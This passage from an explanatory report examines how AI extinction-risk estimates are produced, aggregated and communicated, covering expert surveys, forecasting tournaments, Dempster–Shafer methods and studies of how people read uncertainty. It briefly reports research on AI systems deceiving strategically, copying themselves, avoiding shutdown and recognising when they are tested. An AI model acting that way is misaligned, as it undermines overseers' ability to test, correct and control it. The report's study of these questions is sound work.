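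A doctoral researcher whose email Gary Marcus quoted in his newsletter therefore suggests starting with the decision. The minister only needs to know whether the risk is above 0.25%, not whether it is 3% or 12%. Experts might agree about that even if they could never agree on a number.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons similarly in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, but he has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. He calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He doesn't need an estimate of the total risk for this, but he does need one of how much mathematicians can reduce it, which may be no easier to obtain.

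Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because multiplying billions of lives by almost any probability can justify drastic measures. In the treaty example, an estimate of 1% favours signing and an estimate of 0.01% favours refusing. Their thought experiment was about this kind of error. They also think extinction estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

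Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave them out because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That principle doesn't help anyone find out whether the estimates are too high, though it may be a good one for a legislature. The best reply to them shows that decision-makers can't avoid judging the risk, but it doesn't make any published number reliable. Whoever publishes one still has to explain where it came from.

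### The argument in the press in 2026

After Evan Hubinger's post made p(doom) a public topic in September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in AI as Normal Technology under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider the new estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. In a new preface, they clarify that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone and that they approve of quantitative forecasts in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

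Journalists mostly dropped these qualifications. Shendruk, who quotes the essay, argues that a famous researcher's number is backed only by reputation, and that averaging many such numbers produces another baseless one. She adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. That record is weak evidence, because nobody would be alive to notice if one of the predictions had come true. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares the exchange of estimates to a late-night student conversation, but accepts that AI systems often do things their developers didn't intend.

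The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes a passage from a book by the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks that predictions differ so much "because we are clueless". In the same passage, she judges that superforecasters, who gave much lower estimates than another group of forecasters, are probably closer to the truth. Someone with no idea how large the risk is would have no reason to prefer the lower estimates, so Véliz apparently has a view about its size, even though she doesn't put a number on it.

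Harford argues that even an accurate number may not be enough. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have kept the company from making the wrong product. Similarly, a lawmaker who knew that the risk of extinction was exactly 10% would still have to find out which systems cause it and what could stop them.

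### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert can write the answers as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. For the die, with a star in place of a catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

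Two measures follow from the triplet:

- **Belief** = C, the strength of the evidence for the catastrophe.
- **Plausibility** = C + I, or everything that the evidence against it has not ruled out.

Both come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which statisticians developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Lohn recovers a probability with C/(C + N), the share of the evidence that points towards catastrophe. For the die, this again gives 1/3.

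An expert who says "25%" could have very different triplets in mind. With [0.25, 0.75, 0], the expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks the outcome is a matter of chance, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. With [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the expert knows almost nothing, and what little evidence exists points mostly against catastrophe, so Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997. Only the second expert would expect further research to change the triplet greatly.

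### Combining two experts

In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Their combined Belief depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%.

If the experts mean ignorance, neither has any evidence against catastrophe. The combined evidence fails to support catastrophe only if both experts' evidence fails to support it, so Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32.

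If the experts instead put their remaining weights, 0.85 and 0.80, on no catastrophe, they partly contradict each other. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one supports catastrophe and the other supports no catastrophe. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives a Belief in catastrophe of 0.03/0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and leaves Belief at 0.03.

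| What the experts mean by the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The same estimates of 15% and 20% can therefore produce a Belief of about 3% or about 30%. An analyst can also discount the experts' estimates. If Lohn assigns the remaining probability to no catastrophe but treats each expert as only 30% reliable, Belief is about 8% and Plausibility about 60% under both rules.

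Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for AI because researchers have mostly read the same arguments and test results. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. With two equally weighted experts, this method takes the square root of the product of their values for C, does the same for N and I, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the original 15% and 20%, it gives a Belief of about 0.17 whichever way the experts meant the rest. That is much closer to what most people would expect.

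### Problems with the method

The formula C/(C + N) leaves out ignorance. Applying it to the die means assuming that the hidden sides have stars as often as the visible ones. Applying it to AI means assuming that the evidence nobody has yet would point the same way as the little evidence people do have, which is a strong assumption when I is 0.996.

A common alternative is to divide the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which gives C + I/2. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as pignistic probability, which Philippe Smets proposed for making decisions.

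| Triplet | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], the die | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | About 50% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 100% | 62.5% |

Under the even split, an expert who knows almost nothing should say about 50% instead of 25%. That isn't obviously better, since someone who knew nothing about a thousand catastrophes would have to give each one a 50% chance. But an expert's probability shouldn't double because an analyst chose a different formula.

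The last row shows a worse problem, because an expert with some evidence for catastrophe and none against it gets a probability of 100%, however weak the evidence. Lohn mentions this triplet as another possible meaning of an expert's "25%" but does not convert it.

The choice of formula also affects Lohn's most interesting suggestion, about a survey in which worried experts gave extinction a probability 250 times as high as sceptics did. He shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. With the even split, these triplets give probabilities of 25% and 50%, which differ only by a factor of two. The example shows that people with the same evidence for catastrophe can disagree about the evidence against it, but not that these groups did, since nobody asked them about that evidence.

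Lohn concedes that the rules for combining evidence can give paradoxical results. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) warns that they can produce overconfident and wrong conclusions. In Lotfi Zadeh's classic example, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% certain that it is concussion. Each gives a brain tumour 1%. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting evidence, so the tumour, the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, gets a Belief of 100%. Yager's rule avoids this but assigns almost all the weight to ignorance.

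The names "Belief" and "Plausibility" are another weakness, although Lohn thinks their familiarity is an advantage. A newspaper that reported a "Plausibility of 99.7%" would alarm readers who didn't know that the number came almost entirely from ignorance. Lohn also admits that analysts have had far more practice estimating probabilities, and that Belief and Plausibility are as much an attempt to "quantify the unknowable" as probabilities are. His two extra questions are still worth asking, and an expert can answer them in ordinary sentences, without the formulas.

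### Intervals, confidence scales and plain sentences

The simplest way to show uncertainty about an estimate is to give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that instead of saying a model has a 40% chance of producing inaccurate information, an evaluator could say "between 25% and 50%". The evaluator should also say what the range covers, such as the values she would consider reasonable, the estimates of most experts or the statistical error in a test, because these ranges may differ greatly for the same risk.

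Ranges are most useful when a decision depends on a threshold. If the treaty is justified at any probability above 0.25%, a range of 1% to 30% is enough to support it, but with a range of 0.01% to 30% the minister needs more evidence or a different argument. When people know almost nothing, an honest range may run from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. Kutej and Rass think no range is meaningful in such cases.

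The IPCC grades confidence separately from probability. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. It combines these ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". It can therefore call an outcome "unlikely" with high confidence if a lot of good evidence points against it.

By the IPCC's criteria, an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 would have limited evidence and low agreement, so confidence would be low or very low. The IPCC normally uses its probability terms only for findings in which it has high confidence, and it might well decline to give one here. Its confidence scale suits scientific assessments in which many authors have to explain why they trust some findings more than others. But readers can't tell from a "low confidence" rating whether the true probability is more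 likely to be above or below the estimate, and some may take "low confidence" to mean "low risk".

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) similarly graded evidence about AI. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability to replicate. Three raters judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. Overall, they concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", a term they define as describing the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

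Uuk and colleagues' grades show why missing evidence shouldn't reassure anyone. Researchers can't responsibly release a model to see whether it copies itself across the internet, so confidence about the most dangerous abilities may stay low however large the risk is. Grades also go out of date. Uuk and colleagues judged situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible" based on studies of systems available up to mid-2025. A year later, GPT-6 Astra often recognised that Apollo was testing it.

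Specialists can use more detail. The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell described several levels of uncertainty analysis, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends them for AI. The simplest level identifies only the worst case. The most demanding presents a family of exceedance curves, one for each set of assumptions the analyst considers credible, and shows how confident the analyst is in each. For AI, one curve might assume that small failures predict large ones and another that they don't. Reviewers could then see which assumption matters most, but few newspaper readers would find the graph useful.

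Most readers need a sentence about where the number comes from. Lawmakers also need a range and some idea of which decisions depend on where in that range the true figure lies. A researcher speaking to the public could say, "I think there is about a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2036. That is my judgement from arguments about systems nobody has built, not a measurement, and new evidence could easily move me to 2% or 30%." A company reporting a test could say, "The model failed in 10% of 1,000 runs of this test, and we don't know how often it would fail in ordinary use." Both figures are 10%, but the wording makes clear that the first is a judgement and the second is a measured failure rate.

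## Reporting disagreement among researchers

Researchers can explain exactly what their estimates mean and still give very different numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance of human extinction at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. JLW Newsletter (2026) quotes an undated remark by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that extinction by AI is less likely than an asteroid wiping everyone out. A journalist who quotes only one of them gives readers a false idea of the field, and quoting both isn't much better, because most researchers' estimates lie in between.

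### The published estimates

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the latest, it emailed 19,874 people who had published in one of six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, but the results only came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers' mean estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 18.3%, and the median was 10%. The commentator Richard Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

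In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of summer 2022, specialists and superforecasters made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and then revised their forecasts. The median final estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the tournament's result as "near 3 per cent", which leaves out the estimate from superforecasters, who made up about half of the participants.

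Two smaller polls followed in 2026. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put it at 60–80%, while others called the risk low and a third group thought too little was known to estimate it. In a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

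Individual researchers often leave out the time period or the probability. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes their interviews. Paul Christiano gave no number when he warned of "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

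| Who | Date | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, about 1,500 answers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Mostly none | Quartiles 1%, 10%, 25% |
| AI Impacts survey, 1,321 answers | October 2023 | Same | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
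| Nordic poll, 50 people | 2026 | Extinction or comparable loss of control | 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some gave none |
| Cybernews poll, 103 people | October 2026 | Catastrophe | This century | Over 40% gave at least 10% |
| Williams | September 2026 | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a slowdown | 70% |
| Irving | 2026 | Extinction | None | About 50% |
| Nanda | 2026 | Extinction | None | At least 10% |
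| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | More than 10% |
| LeCun | Undated | Extinction | None | Below the risk from an asteroid |

Few rows in the table describe the same outcome over the same period, so much of the apparent disagreement might disappear if everyone answered the same question. But some would remain, because answers still ranged from "low" to 80% when Svenska Dagbladet defined both the outcome and the period.

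### Different outcomes and different wording

In 2023, Paul Christiano published several estimates together, including a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in some way within the same period. A newspaper could therefore have described him as either more worried or less worried than a colleague who said 30%, depending on which estimate it quoted.

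The tournament shows the same effect across groups. The median AI expert put the probability of AI killing at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. Both estimates are far higher than those for extinction, and the experts' estimate is less than six times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for extinction.

Wording matters even when the outcome stays the same. In the 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports, AI Impacts put three versions of its question to different researchers:

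| Version | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| They do so within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last version describes one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than the first, but the researchers gave it a higher probability. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine, or some researchers may have answered as if advanced AI already existed. Either way, changing a few words of the question had an effect at least as large as the difference between a median of 5% and one of 10%.

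The surveys contain another, even larger inconsistency. In December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about machines that could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, yet the two dates are 56 years apart. Portfolio says that AI Impacts itself doesn't fully understand the gap.

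The response format may also change people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages and about one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X", a 750,000-fold difference. Researchers are used to small numbers and would probably be more consistent, but the result is a good reason to publish the format with the answer.

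In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with a median estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, because someone can hold that estimate and still worry more about something that is happening now. In the December 2024 survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

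A report can also misstate the question that people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after a critic objected. The expected share of panelists who will choose "rapid" is different from the probability that progress will be rapid. If every panelist were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, even though they were all sure that most of the panel would choose something else.

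### Assumptions about timing and regulation

Williams's 70% applies only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he thought there was a 50% chance of either, and that either would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%. He may think neither of these things, but a reader who compares his 70% directly with Hubinger's 10% has to assume that regulation is impossible or makes no difference.

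Low estimates can also depend on governments regulating AI, and one of Hanania's readers points out that citing them as a reason not to regulate would then be a mistake. A forecaster might also expect people to survive because scientific barriers prevent powerful AI, because powerful AI turns out to have harmless goals, or because people can reliably detect and switch off a dangerous system. Four forecasters who each say 1% could have four different reasons, and would want governments to do different things.

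Most of the AI Impacts questions also specify no time frame, so researchers who think superintelligence is a century away can look as worried as those who expect disaster soon.

### Which evidence people accept

After the tournament, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what the disagreement was about. They brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work on a problem together. The worried participants were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025, but the discussions took place in April and May 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4.

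The participants read each other's arguments and discussed them at length. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause extinction or a nearly complete and permanent collapse by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

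One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Most of the disagreement was therefore about questions that neither side expected to settle soon.

The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants expected faster change and gave such arguments more weight. These differences can lead to very different estimates of risk. Suppose two people consider an argument that would imply a 50% chance of catastrophe if it were sound, and neither sees any other danger. If one thinks the argument has a 40% chance of being sound and the other gives it a 0.2% chance, their estimates of catastrophe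 will be 20% and 0.1%. They could differ this much, by a factor of 200, even if they agreed about every experiment on today's models.

The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Some sceptics expected AI to transform the world but thought extinction was improbable. One participant has since put p(doom) at 20–30% and the chance of extinction below 5%. Calling the 11 people "sceptics" therefore makes them sound less worried about AI than they were.

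Rosenberg and colleagues chose 22 people from opposite ends of the debate, so their study can't show how AI researchers in general disagree. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 and found that the least worried tended to be the least familiar with ideas such as "instrumental convergence", which holds that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of it. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to read them.

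Field's explanation can't account for the gap between Rosenberg's groups, because the sceptics had spent two months considering the arguments. It is more plausible for AI researchers in general, many of whom work on narrow technical problems and have never had a professional reason to think about extinction.

### Who answers

About 90% of the people AI Impacts emailed in 2024 did not reply. Of those who did, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. If researchers with that view had been twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up about 34% of everyone invited. If they had been half as likely, they would make up about 68%.

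The project's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. In 2023, the researchers compared response rates across groups and found that most were similar. This is some reassurance, but the more worried members of each group could still have been more likely to respond. The sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts draws on. Several of the highest estimates from named individuals come from current or former employees of those companies.

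Non-random samples can be even less representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, which used a version of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times the mean in the 2023 survey. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, but the organisers also added a note about "unimpeded" AI, replaced free answers with ranges, and asked the question more than two years later.

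The interviews with Irving and Nanda come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that filmed 22 current and former employees of AI companies and has published 12 of the interviews. Smartmania reports, and Palisade itself says, that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more willing to take part, and that safety teams were overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that senior people at these companies hold such views but provide almost none about how common the views are.

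Researchers can reduce selection bias by seeking out people who would otherwise not take part. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) promised participants anonymity and asked each to suggest others who might have different perspectives. Researchers can also put the same questions to several groups and report each group's answers separately. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did this with economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. Readers can then see whether a result depends on whom the researchers asked.

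Additional respondents provide less evidence when their opinions aren't independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. These answers probably echo published surveys of experts, as the paper warns, so adding them to the experts' answers would count some opinions twice. The same problem applies to people, to a lesser degree. Three professors in one city who give estimates of 60–80% may have reached them independently or convinced one another.

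### Summarising the same answers

The December 2024 survey supports several accurate headlines that sound very different. One is "AI researchers put the risk at 18%", which uses the mean. A quarter of the answers were at or below 1%, half were at or below 10%, and three-quarters were at or below 25%, so the lowest three-quarters can contribute at most 9 percentage points to the mean. The other 9 or so must come from the most worried quarter, whose average answer was at least 37%. The mean is therefore sensitive to how worried that quarter is, although nobody knows whether its members are better judges than the rest.

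The median of 10% avoids this problem but can jump. It doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, while the mean for the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so a headline saying that researchers' fears had doubled in a year would be technically accurate but misleading. The median can jump because people tend to answer in round numbers, and few say 7% or 8%. If slightly more than half answer 5% or less, a few changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10%.

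Another accurate headline is that half of the AI researchers who replied see at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. The words "at least" are essential. Since the median answer was 10%, no more than half gave a higher answer, and the share who did could be as low as 26%, the share who answered 25% or more. A journalist who wrote that half see "more than 10%" might therefore overstate the number of researchers who do by nearly a factor of two.

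Quartiles are the best short summary, because they show the typical answer and the disagreement in three numbers. The full histogram also shows how far the answers extend beyond 25%, but its appearance depends on its scale. Hanania describes a chart of an earlier survey in which the answers were spread roughly evenly from 0.1% to 100% on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same space. On an ordinary scale, about two-thirds of those answers would fall in the first tenth of the chart. Answers spread this way would have a median of about 3% and a mean of about 14%, so we should expect a large gap between the two even without a separate group of alarmists.

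Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey and released his code, which anyone can use to try other summaries of the answers (*Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*).

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited two camps for their adversarial collaboration, so an article about it can reasonably describe two camps. That description fits the survey poorly, because half of the researchers gave answers between 1% and 25%. An article that interviews one person who expects extinction and one who thinks the idea is absurd leaves those researchers out.

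Verbal estimates can obscure disagreement even more than numerical ones. Bloomberg, in an article summarised in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, answered the question of whether AI will kill everyone with "nobody knows" and, as a second-best answer, "probably not", while calling the odds worryingly high. In Rosenberg's study, the median sceptic gave a probability of 0.12% and the median worried participant gave 20%, so both would agree with "probably not".

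Some readers want a single number that combines the two groups' estimates, but the result depends heavily on the formula. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 25% is about 13%, while averaging the logarithms of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, gives about 1.8%. The ordinary average is appropriate for someone who thinks one of the groups is right but has no idea which. Averaging the log odds treats the estimates more like two noisy measurements of the same thing, and a very confident sceptic can lower the result a lot. This method also fails when someone answers 0% or 100%, as some researchers did in the 2023 survey. Neither result is close to what a typical member of either group believes, so a writer who gives a combined number should print the two estimates beside it.

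### Whether forecasting records can identify the better judges

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-term forecasts to see whether one group had a clearly better record, which would let readers give its estimate more weight. The specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the questions settled by then. The institute also found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy and how much long-term risk they saw.

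The superforecasters and AI experts differed more on AI itself. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four tests of AI ability, and the experts had given 24.6%. One question was whether an AI would achieve a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

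This result should make readers somewhat less confident in very low estimates that rely on slow change. It doesn't show that the experts' 3% is right, because AI could win every mathematics competition and still be easy to control. The experts predicted progress better than the other group did, but they still underestimated it badly. The four tests of AI ability are also only weak evidence, because a single unexpected advance in training could have raised the scores on all of them.

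### How an outsider might weigh the disagreement

Timothy Gowers says he joined the AI safety institute's advisory panel because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, not because he was an expert. His October 2026 essay describes the debate as a series of layers. The bottom layer is the objections people think of when they first hear about the risk. Above it are the standard replies, then replies to those, and so on. His own objections had long belonged to the bottom layer. For example, in a recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2025, he argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone.

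Outsiders who can't fully judge the arguments can still judge experts by how well they know the objections and replies. A professor who dismisses the risk with an objection that specialists answered years ago, and who doesn't seem to know the answer, deserves less weight than one who explains why the answer fails. The same applies to a worried researcher who has never considered the sceptics' replies. This test might have helped outsiders judge many of the researchers in Field's survey. It would have done little to separate the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, who knew each other's replies and still disagreed.

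What outsiders read also affects which objections look naive to them. Gowers rewrote his essay largely in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he got from a mathematician who had turned to AI safety. Someone who started with Narayanan and Kapoor might instead have concluded that the worried side had left old objections unanswered. Gowers also acknowledges a bias of his own, which is that he put off reading about the subject partly because he feared it would oblige him to act. Bias can also run the other way, or depend on who pays the researcher. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company employs her.

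Hanania, also an outsider, concluded from the survey results that "the field can't agree on anything". One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, since both are far too high. The minister with the 0.25% threshold for signing a treaty would have reason to sign at either of the tournament's median estimates, 0.38% and 3%, or at the worried participants' 20%. Only the sceptics' 0.12% would be a reason to refuse, so the minister could ignore most of the dispute and concentrate on whether the sceptics are right to distrust long theoretical arguments.

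## How audiences respond to numbers, words and warnings

People can understand a warning about AI without trusting it, and trust it without worrying or acting on it. A reader might correctly remember that a researcher gave extinction a 10% chance, suspect him of marketing his company's product, and do nothing differently. An experiment that measures only one of understanding, trust and worry is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

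Persuading people moves them towards the speaker's view, while informing them gives them a more accurate idea of the evidence, whichever way their view moves. For example, someone who believes that most AI researchers expect extinction should become less worried on learning that the median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment in AI Impacts' surveys was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Experiments with AI warnings have mostly measured persuasion, partly because nobody knows the true probability of a catastrophe, which researchers would need to score readers' estimates. They could still check whether readers know what the speaker claimed, about which systems and over what period.

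### Percentages, frequencies and pictures

The format of a number can change people's decisions. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient from a psychiatric hospital. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused. Of those who read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% refused. The first wording may have made them picture the violent patients.

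People also tend to neglect the denominator of a frequency. Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997), in *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous Than 24.14%*, found that people rated a cancer as riskier when it was described as killing 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when it was described as killing 24.14 out of 100. Small probabilities are easier to compare if they share a denominator, so a writer should put "50 in 10,000" rather than "1 in 200" beside "3 in 10,000".

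Frequencies suit medicine because they can describe real groups of similar patients. There is no such group for human extinction, so "a 1 in 10 chance of extinction" has to refer to ten imagined futures, or to ten predictions made with the same confidence. A percentage avoids this problem, but some readers will mistake it for a measurement.

Pictures can mislead in a similar way. *Foreground:Background Salience* (Stone et al., 2003) found that pictures of only the people harmed made participants keener to avoid a risk than numbers did. The effect was weaker when the picture also showed everyone else at risk. A common graphic for a 10% risk shows 100 human figures with ten shaded. If it were used for a 10% risk of extinction, it would wrongly suggest that a tenth of humanity dies. A hundred small globes with ten shaded would represent that risk more accurately.

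Comparisons with familiar risks help people judge size. Road accidents kill roughly 1 in 8,500 Americans a year, so a 10% risk of extinction spread evenly over ten years would give each person a yearly chance of death more than 80 times as high. This comparison ignores the difference between scattered deaths and the death of everyone. Comparisons can also imply a judgement about what risk is acceptable. Axios wrote that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, which is true but is also an argument for stopping AI development.

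### Admitting uncertainty

Scientists and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear the public will trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this fear is justified in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated how uncertain the number seemed and how much they trusted the number and the report's writers.

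The table shows the average effects across the four online experiments, compared with stating no uncertainty. Effects are measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the number as uncertain | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If trust follows a bell curve, about 56% of people who saw no uncertainty trusted the number more than the typical person who saw the range did. For the verbal statement, the share was about 71%. Even the verbal statement reduced trust in the source only modestly.

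The comparison was somewhat unfair because the verbal caveat, "somewhat higher or lower", gives readers much less information than a range does, and they may reasonably have suspected a larger error. The result is a good reason to prefer a range to a vague caveat, but it doesn't show that people would react badly to a precise statement in words.

In the third experiment, a range printed beside the central estimate did not significantly lower trust in the number, but a range alone did, and so did "±99,000". The word "estimated" had no effect on trust, apparently because readers did not take it as a sign of uncertainty. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. A reader who sees "10% (between 5% and 20%)" might therefore react much as they would to "10% (between 1% and 50%)", unless the writer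 explains that the first range is fairly narrow.

When van der Bles and colleagues used migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less in every format, but showing uncertainty as a range had about the same effect on them as on everyone else.

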